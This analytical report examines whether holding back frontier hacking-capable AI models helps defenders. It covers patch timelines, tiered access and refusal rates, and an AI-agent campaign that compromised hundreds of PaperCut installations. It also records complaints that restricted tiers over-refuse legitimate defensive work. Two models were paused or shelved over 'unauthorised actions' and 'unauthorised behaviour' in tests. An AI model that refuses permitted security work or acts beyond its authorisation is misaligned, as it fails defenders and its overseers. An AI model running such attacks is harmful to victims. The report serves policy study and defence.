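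Amodei's estimate of the American lead over Chinese models is longer, though rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It is an executive's judgement of overall ability, not a measurement. The gap between American companies can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which can also complete The Last Ones, 16 days after Glasswing began. However, GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards, which AISI had switched off for its testing. If the safeguards on closed rivals hold, the open-weight lag is therefore the better guide to when attackers get the ability.

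The more often developers release new models, the sooner a held model goes out of date. By the release dates in Epoch's data, Anthropic released a new Opus model about every ten weeks between November 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI released five numbered GPT models in roughly the same period, or about one every six weeks. A four-month hold would span one or two Opus releases and about three of OpenAI's. Most of these releases were small improvements, however. Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index, while the average gap between open and closed models was eight points. Defenders do not have to search all their code again after every release, but they may have to after a jump like the one in April.

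| Measure | Length | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 |
| Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models |
| Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier |
| Amodei's estimate | 6 to 12 months | American and Chinese models, by judgement |
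| Interval between releases | About 6 to 10 weeks | Successive models from one company |

These figures could shrink. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If rivals that trail Anthropic speed up just as much, they will make up the same difference in performance in half the time. If only Anthropic speeds up, the gap will grow.

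A developer that is catching up can also give fixes more time to spread by delaying its own release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at exploiting flaws, so that it could test and strengthen its own controls. Fixes in Glasswing's open-source work also took about two weeks to write on average.

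### From a suspected flaw to a fix

Finding flaws is now the quick part of securing software. Anthropic reported on 22 May that, within about a month, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

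Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table gives Anthropic's figures for what happened after the model reported flaws of high or critical severity.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked, real and serious | 1,094 |
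| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Researchers had checked 28% of the model's serious findings by reproducing each flaw, reassessing its severity and looking for an existing fix. Six outside security firms did most of this work for Anthropic. About 9% of the checked findings were not real flaws, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had judged. That is a good record for an automated tool, but more than a third of the reports would still have misled maintainers about what to fix first, when they were already overwhelmed by poor AI-written bug reports.

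Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who preferred to receive them that way. The model had rated 175 of these as serious, and those 175 are included in the 530. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The true average may be longer, because only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported had a patch by 22 May, and an average of only those would leave out the slowest fixes. Anthropic expected many more patches, since most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure period, and it acknowledged missing some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it also blamed an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", a problem that a longer disclosure period would not fix.

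Companies that fix their own code move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling a code-scanning tool called Claude Security, customers used it with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That count includes all severities, so it is not directly comparable with 75. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually pass through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that paying maintainers could make a hold more useful than extending it by a few weeks would.

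Writing patches faster also gives customers more of them to test and install. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing.

### Getting the fix onto machines

Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, so a browser fix ships within days, and most users' machines install it with little effort. Fixes to shared components take more steps to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library has a patch, but a device stays exposed until its manufacturer builds the new version into an update and the owner installs it. Manufacturers stop supporting old devices, so some will never get the fix.

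Organisations with many machines take longer than individuals to install fixes. Verizon reported in its 2024 review of data breaches that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities on the American government's list of flaws under attack. About 8% were still open after a year. These figures predate the present models. They also cover flaws that security staff had a strong reason to fix first, so ordinary flaws probably take longer.

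Hospitals and utilities are slower still. A hospital often cannot update the software on a scanner or an infusion pump until the manufacturer has approved the change, and it needs a time when no patient is using the machine. Patching the industrial control systems that run pumps, turbines and production lines may mean stopping that equipment. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year may wait months to install a fix that took a week to write. A Eurasia Review article on the shrinking time for cyber defence accepts that an urgent patch can itself interrupt an industrial process, and treats this as a serious objection to faster patching.

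American rules set deadlines for some of these organisations. A 2019 directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on systems connected to the internet and 30 days for high-severity ones. A 2021 directive normally allowed two weeks for recent flaws that attackers were known to be using and six months for older ones. Neither directive binds private hospitals or water companies, although many follow CISA's list of exploited flaws by choice. In January 2025 the American health department proposed similar deadlines of 15 and 30 days for organisations that hold patients' records.

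The electricity sector's rules are binding but leave more time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the high-voltage grid, requires operators of the grid's more important systems to review new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each patch that applies or write a dated plan for limiting the risk. An operator can comply while leaving a machine unpatched for 70 days, and for longer under a plan. The standard generally does not cover the local networks that deliver power to homes.

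Because some organizations are slow to install fixes, delaying a model's release is most valuable to those least able to finish patching before the delay ends. A browser maker can use a few months well because it controls both the fix and its delivery. A water company gets most of its fixes from suppliers, so it can start installing them only after everyone earlier in the supply chain has finished.

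### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives defenders a model on the first day of a hold and that finding a typical flaw, checking it and shipping a fix takes 90 days. Suppose also that half of the remaining unpatched machines get the fix in every 90 days after that. If the lead lasts *L* days, the share of machines with the patch when rivals catch up is

1 − 0.5^((*L* − 90)/90).

A four-month lead (120 days) leaves only 30 days for installation. That is a third of the 90-day half-life, so about 21% of machines have the patch by the end of the lead. These numbers are illustrative, and the table also shows results for a half-life of 55 days, the figure from Verizon's review.

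| Lead | Patched, 90-day half-life | Patched, 55-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21% | 31% |
| 7 months | 60% | 78% |
| 12 months | 88% | 97% |

The share of machines patched by the end of a hold depends much more on the length of the lead than on which half-life is right. Within the range of leads that AISI measured on hacking tests, that share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half. This is why people who look at the same evidence disagree about whether holds work, and why a few months gained by starting the search earlier can matter so much.

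Supporters of a hold can also try to speed up fixing or installation. With a four-month lead and a 90-day half-life, cutting the time to find and fix flaws from 90 days to 30 raises the share patched from 21% to 50%. Halving the half-life to 45 days raises it only to 37%, because only about 30 days are left for installation. With a twelve-month lead, quicker installation helps more, raising the share to 98%, compared with 92% for quicker fixing. Developers who expect a short lead should therefore focus on checking findings and helping maintainers write patches.

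The formula overestimates how quickly slow organisations patch. With a 55-day half-life, it predicts that only 1% of machines remain unpatched after a year, but Verizon found 8%. Some machines belong to owners who don't know they have them or who cannot get an update. A single half-life also ignores differences between sectors. In the example, an electricity operator that uses its full 70 days installs the patch on day 160, after a four-month lead has ended but before a seven-month lead would end.

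The share of machines patched also does not translate directly into harm avoided. When attackers had to work through targets by hand, an organisation with an unpatched machine might escape because the attackers ran out of time. If software does the searching, attackers can reach all of the 40% of machines that remain unpatched after seven months.

### Published fixes inform attackers

Once fixes start to come out, a model much weaker than the held one may be able to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes. The example so far leaves this out, because it assumes that attackers can do nothing until they get a model as good as the held one. A hold that produces thousands of patches therefore also gives attackers thousands of hints that they can use with the models they already have.

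*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch's experiment with GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix can appear in its public code before the next release delivers it to the browser's roughly 200 million users. Epoch tested whether the model could use those early fixes to attack the version people were still running. Epoch gave the model up to 48 hours and only information that was public when each version came out. An attack succeeded if it stole a file from a visitor who clicked nothing.

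GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No company hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The $1,000 excludes more than $100,000 that Epoch spent on preparation and earlier tests. An attacker would have to pay some of that once, but could then reuse the work on every new version. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release, and similar attacks should now be harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not treat that as proof that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model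 might succeed. They make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

Six successes on one browser, with one useful extra flaw, show that an open-weight model some months behind the frontier can use the patch gap in a product whose maker ships updates quickly, though not that any patch in any product is exploitable within two days. Most software makers ship updates more slowly than Mozilla. Keeping source code private offers only partial protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos could read the fixes in Windows from the finished program.

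Criminals have already used the same interval. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, traced a campaign against PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing. PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. On 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the advisory and both versions of the software and started AI agents, which broke into the first real victim in just under four hours. When the full campaign began the next day, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

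By 2 September, six days after the advisory, the attacker had compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half were in education, while 8 were in health or social care and 13 in manufacturing, energy or utilities. GreyNoise thinks these proportions mostly reflect who buys the product. An organisation could have met a two-week deadline for installing the patch and still been compromised first.

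The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, although OpenAI software directed them. Holding back a frontier model would not have prevented the campaign, because the attacker didn't need one. A delay could have helped only if it had let PaperCut find and fix the flaws before outsiders knew where to look, and if customers had then installed the update before someone studied it. The attacker also gained control of some victims' wider networks through flaws dating from 2021 that they had never patched.

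Attackers may not need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public fix was available. Open-source projects usually discuss a serious flaw within a small group before announcing it, and the software developer Simon Willison thinks AI now finds flaws too quickly for that practice to work. One account doesn't show how often agents find flaws from so little information. If it is common, the 90 days of confidentiality in a disclosure policy protect users less than they used to, because attackers can start searching from any leak about what a fix concerns.

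Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes out of public code until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. The experiment also supports sending defenders reports in stages during a hold, because a maintainer who receives 50 reports at once will be exposed for longer than one who can ship each fix as it is ready.

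### Protection without a patch

Many defenders can make a machine safer before installing a patch by taking it off the open internet, restricting who may connect to it, or separating it from the rest of the network. The article in Eurasia Review argues that readiness should mean how much an organisation can protect while repairs are pending, and proposes measuring the time from a usable warning to a confirmed safeguard. A quarterly report that most patches were eventually installed would not show how long the organisation was exposed.

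The PaperCut attacks offer some evidence for this. Cloudflare's web firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a server, stopped the attacker at one or more targets. GreyNoise also found that the attacker got full control of the network at only 12 organisations. That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because although some of the other 383 organisations had good defences, the attacker had not yet followed up at others. Where it did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes.

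In October, attackers took over cooling controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, and another wave reached more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries in early November. The attackers set some controllers to extreme temperatures, which spoiled goods. There is no public evidence that AI was involved, and investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in. France's national incident-response agency advised operators to remove the control pages from the public internet and restore access through protected networks. Operators could do this without waiting for the manufacturer, and it would also have protected them against a flaw that nobody had found yet.

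The most practical way for hospitals and utilities to deal with the shortage of time is to decide beforehand which connections to cut in an emergency, who may order it and which services must stay on. Eurasia Review recommends that operators agree such restrictions in advance and rehearse recovery, so that they can act on a Friday evening warning without waiting for a meeting. It would leave riskier steps, such as shutting down part of a plant, to people who are accountable for the result. In September 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a draft of new security guidance for operational technology that emphasises the importance of safety and reliability in these systems. The guidance is not binding, and the draft was open for comment until 30 November.

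These measures have drawbacks. A hospital that isolates a scanner may have to move images by hand, and a water company that cuts a contractor's remote access has to send someone to the site. Isolation also needs staff who know what equipment they have and how it connects, and the worst-protected organisations often lack them. Isolation may not remove an attacker who is already inside. Browsers have to visit untrusted websites, so their users depend on fast updates. Weekly releases help, but an attacker whose model can build an exploit in 12 hours still has most of a week to use it.

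Containment can nevertheless make up for a short lead. In the worked example with a 90-day half-life, a four-month lead left 21% of machines patched. If operators had also isolated half of the remaining machines, the share with some protection would rise to 60%, as much as patching alone would reach in seven months. An isolated machine is less safe than a patched one, and operators would have to keep up the restrictions until the patch arrived. But they could start on the first day of a hold or earlier, since isolating a machine does not require knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

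## Whether a hold costs defenders more than attackers

A hold keeps the model from attackers, but also from every defender the developer doesn't give early access. That would include most of the hospitals and water companies that would have to isolate machines during the hold. Opponents of holds say this denies defenders more ability than general release would give attackers.

### What each side would lose

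The usual alternative to a hold is to sell everyone a version of the model with safeguards. Suppose the developer would give its chosen defenders the unrestricted version in either case, so a hold affects only everyone else. Let *s* be the fraction of the unrestricted model's improvement over existing tools that an honest user would get from the public version, and *a* the fraction an attacker would get. Let *m* be the share of all defensive work that the chosen defenders do. A hold then deprives defenders of (1 − *m*)*s* and attackers of *a*.

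If *m* is 0.4, *s* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.2, defenders lose 0.3 from the hold and attackers lose 0.2, so general release would be better. The hold is better if the safeguards leak and *a* rises to 0.4, or if the chosen defenders do 70% of the work (*m* = 0.7), because the other defenders then lose only 0.15. These numbers are invented, and the formula gives equal weight to a gain in ability on either side. Someone who thinks an attacker does more harm with a new tool than a defender prevents should give *a* more weight.

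If both sides can download a comparable open-weight model, *s* and *a* fall towards zero and the hold hardly matters. Mythos Preview was well ahead of such models. On ExploitBench, an American government test of how many attack goals a model reaches when building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5, the best public model from another American company, scored 40.7. The open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the Mythos hold ended, scored 21.4. Defenders outside Project Glasswing could therefore use a model closer to Mythos than attackers who relied on open weights could, but only for tasks GPT-5.5 would perform, because its public version restricts risky security work.

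### What access did for the Glasswing firms

These scores come from the most detailed study of what a restricted release does for defenders, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk collected every flaw added to the CVE list, an international register of disclosed vulnerabilities, between January 2024 and October 2026. He added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database, for a total of 177,104. He also used the catalogues of flaws known to have been exploited by attackers that the American agency CISA and the security company VulnCheck keep.

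Mosk compared 13 Glasswing members (the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. None of the Chinese firms could join, because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. He used difference-in-differences, measuring how much each group's monthly disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and taking the difference between the two changes as the effect of access. The method works if the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. The groups showed no sign of diverging in the months before access, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a launch date one year earlier.

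Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws a month per firm on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of flaws that an outsider can exploit over the network without an account roughly doubled. The increase included both flaws that a crash can confirm and subtler ones, such as missing permission checks, that no automatic test can confirm.

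The firms were evidently finding new flaws and not just disclosing a backlog of old ones. The median time between reserving a flaw's CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws per firm per month before access and 32 after.

Software makers did not take longer to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to them. Linux distributions also passed fixes on as quickly as before. But both measures cover only flaws that makers had fixed and disclosed, and the flaws that are hardest to fix may still be waiting for a fix. Glasswing partners reported finding ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month for all 13 firms.

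### Bug hunters outside the group

Large software makers pay bug bounties to outside researchers who find flaws, and these researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and nearly two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese makers. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies outside the programme, because skilled people moved to code that no one was searching with Mythos.

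The decline may partly continue an older trend, since these researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already falling gradually during 2025. It is also small in absolute terms. Even the 981 researchers who had specialised in Glasswing code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years.

Newcomers more than made up for it. Reports from individuals with no named employer rose from about 11 per Glasswing firm per month to 33. Mosk's data do not show what tools they used, but public models probably helped. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones (quoted on the link blog skybrian-links). This weakens the claim that a hold leaves outside researchers helpless. They could still find many flaws, and mostly lacked the strongest tool for proving that a flaw was dangerous.

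### Whether attackers lost anything

Mosk also found no sign that more disclosures led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds. The share that attackers were already using on the day of publication fell by about 70%. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because the programme included only 13 firms.

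The Glasswing firms disclosed, both before and after the launch, about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers went on to exploit within three months. At about 380 disclosures a month, that is 1.7%. If the firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls below 0.9% without any drop in attacks. The falling share shows that attackers weren't using the extra flaws, but it isn't evidence that fixing them stopped any attack.

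Mosk's numbers can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. A benefit might also take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, but attackers had not yet used more of this code.

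Wider figures from Google's threat intelligence group are less reassuring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, the group reported in October that monthly disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year and that the number of exploited flaws was rising similarly. Google's figures and Mosk's count of exploited flaws could both be right if attackers turned to products from makers without access, or if exploitation rose after May, when Mosk's count ends.

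### Whether the comparison is fair

The size of Mosk's main result depends on which firms he compares and which other factors he controls for. The table converts his estimates into percentages.

| Comparison for the Glasswing firms | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms, to September 2026 | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | 90% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
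| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% |

The last comparison uses the most similar firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet, and gives the smallest and statistically weakest estimate. Much of the gap may come from timing. This comparison ends in May, and the effect measured against Chinese firms was much smaller in the first two months than later. Mosk had to stop in May because some of the 26 firms may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined Glasswing in June. Oracle, for example, disclosed 67 flaws a month in April and May and more than 700 a month from June to September, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had Mythos by then.

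Mosk's estimate for Opus 4.6 matters more to the argument over holds, because Anthropic released that model to the public in February, though not to Chinese firms. He credits it with a rise of about 57%, separate from the 63% he attributes to Mythos. The 57% probably overstates Opus's effect, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March. Even so, some of the improvement came with a model that any Western company could buy.

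Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison group. Five of them, mostly makers of routers and other network equipment, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws. Chinese law requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids sharing details with foreign organisations other than the maker. If Beijing had tightened these rules after the launch, the Glasswing effect would look larger than it was. Mosk checked for this and found that Chinese makers published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46 before it. He concedes that public data could not reveal flaws the authorities withheld altogether. Adding Russian firms barely helps, because the nine he could include contributed only 10 flaws.

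These checks make it likely that access to Mythos helped the firms that had it, but they don't measure how much the hold harmed everyone else. Anthropic would have barred Chinese and Russian firms from the model under a general release too, so the gap between them and the Glasswing firms measures the value of having Mythos. Measuring the harm from the hold would require knowing how companies that Anthropic does serve would have fared with the public version in April.

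### Daybreak and its refusals

OpenAI also screens defenders, but admits far more of them. Its Daybreak programme grew out of a scheme with three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and a more permissive cyber version for specialised work. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, ten times Glasswing's membership. Applicants go through an identity check, and OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September.

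How much help an approved defender gets depends heavily on their tier. In August the company tested how often its models answered advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier cyber model | 57.3% |
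| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The Blue tier was almost worthless for this kind of work. OpenAI chose the requests, and completing one means only that the model answered, not that the answer worked. But for many defenders the obstacle is permission rather than a lack of skill in the general model. With a limit of 300 turns, Sol on the Blue tier did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full exploits.

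The gap persisted in the next generation of models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test of attacks over a network, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every one.

In July or later, Max Justicz, an engineer who hunts for software flaws as a hobby, pointed Sol, with Blue access, at software used by the Ubuntu operating system. Within two hours it found a flaw that could let attackers take over servers. He has since complained that OpenAI "nerfed" the Blue tier, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that other security professionals say such limits hamper defenders while criminals use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

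Justicz's remark is one user's impression, but OpenAI's refusal figures support the broader complaint. It is less clear that attackers gain an overall advantage. Defenders can run the same stripped models, as Hugging Face did when closed tools refused to help, and they can also use a stronger closed model for work it doesn't refuse. The limits therefore shrink the defenders' advantage and could eliminate it for exploit work. They most harm small organisations that lack the hardware or staff to run an open-weight model.

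Justicz joined the programme by uploading a photograph of his driving licence. This is quick for a volunteer, but a criminal with a stolen licence might manage it too. A programme this easy to enter can't safely remove every refusal, which is one reason the most capable models require stricter checks. GPT-6 Cyber customers must also use multi-factor login and connect from approved internet addresses, according to Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos încât l-a clasificat la* (2026).

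### What maintainers confirmed

OpenAI's case for restricted tools rests largely on what GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox and the Linux kernel. The Firefox findings are better documented. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model found unknown high-severity flaws in a browser that earlier frontier models had already helped to harden, and that it helped Mozilla ship fixes to millions of users (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Mozilla's bulletin for Firefox 159, published on 27 October, also credits OpenAI researchers with several of the fixed flaws, but the total of 81 comes from OpenAI.

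The Linux results have less outside confirmation. OpenAI's agents reported 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724. They wrote working exploits for 1,169, which OpenAI reduced to 948 by grouping those that the same patch would fix. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same system. All 948 exploits let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it, so they help an intruder who has gained access or a dishonest user on a shared server.

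Ten days later, the main kernel contained fixes for 61 flaws and another 43 were in staging, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026). Together that is 11% of the 948. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reported that owners had patched all the flaws, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". His remark was about AI's effect on kernel work in general and doesn't confirm OpenAI's total.

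The search cost about $1.2 million, which is affordable for a company of OpenAI's size but far beyond a volunteer's budget. Nobody outside the Red tier could have repeated it with the same model. The search is fair evidence that a restricted release can help people who never get access, provided the developer searches on their behalf and their maintainers can handle the results.

### Defenders outside the group

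How much a hold hurts defenders depends partly on *m*, the share of defence that insiders do. Mosk's data allow a rough estimate. Of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers later exploited, 221 were in Glasswing firms' products and about 1,400 in other makers' products, so the programme's named members accounted for only 14%. Their share was about 40% in CISA's catalogue, which concentrates on software in American government networks. Both figures understate the programme's reach, because partners also searched open-source code, more than 40 other members went unnamed, and one Windows flaw can expose far more machines than a flaw in an obscure plug-in.

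If the figure is 40%, a hold sets defenders back more than attackers unless the public version would help attackers at least 60% as much as it would help honest users. If it is 14%, the threshold is 86%. Supporters of a hold must therefore believe either that safeguards barely reduce the help attackers get relative to honest users, or that attackers do much more harm with the same tool.

Customers of the Glasswing firms get some of the programme's benefits. A hospital that runs Windows gets Microsoft's fixes, and Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to nearly 600 from June to September. But the same hospital gets no such help with a scanner whose maker is not a member. Owners of Chinese routers also lack this help, wherever they live, and criminals use large numbers of infected routers to attack other people.

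Banks are harder to judge. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and Mosk put five of its large American competitors in the comparison group. None of the six published any flaws in nearly three years, because banks mostly use other companies' software or write their own for internal use. The study would therefore miss any benefit JPMorganChase got and any harm its rivals suffered by waiting. It would miss effects on water companies and power stations for the same reason.

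All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States, and none was a foreign government. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks within a week of the launch, but such tests don't fix real government networks. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't tell which allied governments or banks got access. Allies could use public models and fixes from American suppliers, but they had to ask a private company for anything more.

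OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to help small defenders, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. The priorities are water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. It starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

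At the price of the Linux search, $1 billion would pay for more than 800 similar searches. That would help a utility with unexamined software more than it would help overloaded open-source volunteers, who need paid time to check and merge fixes. A pilot with an American body that shares threat information among thousands of public organisations looks better suited to small operators, because it offers guided training and help in coordinating repairs as well as access. OpenAI has also offered technical help and up to $1 million in free credits to states and utilities hit by attacks on water systems. OpenAI says teams fixed flaws while the water kept running.

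### Evidence that could settle the question

No study of Glasswing or Daybreak covers a general release of an unrestricted frontier cyber model, because neither company behind them has made one. Claude Fable 5 came closest, but its safeguards pass security requests to a weaker model. It also reached every eligible customer at once, a week after Glasswing expanded, so there is no similar group without it to compare against. Anyone can use open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, but they are less capable than frontier models, and attackers and defenders get them on the same day.

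A developer could estimate *s* and *a* before it decides by giving the safeguarded version to ordinary defenders and to testers paid to misuse it. It would then count the tasks each group completed that the group could not complete with existing tools. OpenAI's refusal figures provide only part of this information, because they measure what the model withholds from everyone but not whether it treats attackers differently from honest users. Investigators could also record which models attackers used in each serious break-in, as GreyNoise did for the PaperCut campaign. If attackers moved to closed models after each general release, *a* would be larger than expected from the safeguards alone.

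A developer could measure how a hold affects defenders most clearly by admitting applicants in random order. If 400 water companies applied and the developer could support only 200 at once, it could choose the first 200 by lot, admit the rest three months later, and compare how many known flaws each group still had on internet-connected systems. Comparing break-ins would take longer because they are rare. OpenAI's staged rollout of GPT-6 Cyber could provide a first comparison if the company chose the order by lot.

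## What holds have cost developers, and whether rivals followed

A developer that lost a lot by holding back one model is unlikely to hold back another to help defenders, especially if its rivals kept selling theirs. The delays of 2026 provide the first substantial evidence of how much developers lost and whether rivals kept selling, although much of it comes from the companies themselves.

### The delays of 2026

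The table lists the main delays that American developers chose. It leaves out the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

| Developer and model | What it delayed | Length | Stated reason | What rivals released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | General release | About four months, February to June | Time for defenders, and better safeguards | GPT-5.5 |
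| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Some internal work, then release | About four weeks, August to September | Critical hacking ability | GLM-5.3 |
| Anthropic, unreleased models | Some training | Several weeks in the summer | Unauthorised actions during tests | GLM-5.3 |
| Meta, Muse | Launch | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear without dates |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra out by late November | Unauthorised behaviour | Four Gemini 4 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
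| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Wider access | Perhaps two weeks from 30 September | Unclear | Claude Opus 5.5, eight days earlier |
| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Open-ended, announced 30 November | Better misuse classifiers | Too early to say |
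| Anthropic, models that advance the frontier | Use in research on more capable models | 14 days each | Time to study a model before it helps build the next | Not relevant, since sales can go ahead |

Only the Mythos delay was a full hold for hardening, in which chosen defenders already had the finished model. The closest other case was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet its tightened controls on 7 August. AFP reported that OpenAI began offering the model to selected customers on 3 September. Even then, only a small group of testers was to get its full hacking abilities.

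Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's Muse delay on 15 September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Google at first restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Freedom Bunker reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Argon was one of them, the restriction lasted about two weeks, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary staged launch.

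The figure for Mythos probably overstates the delay caused by the hold. Amodei counts from February, when Anthropic first had models of that class, but every developer tests a finished model before selling it. If that normally takes six weeks, the extra delay was closer to two and a half months.

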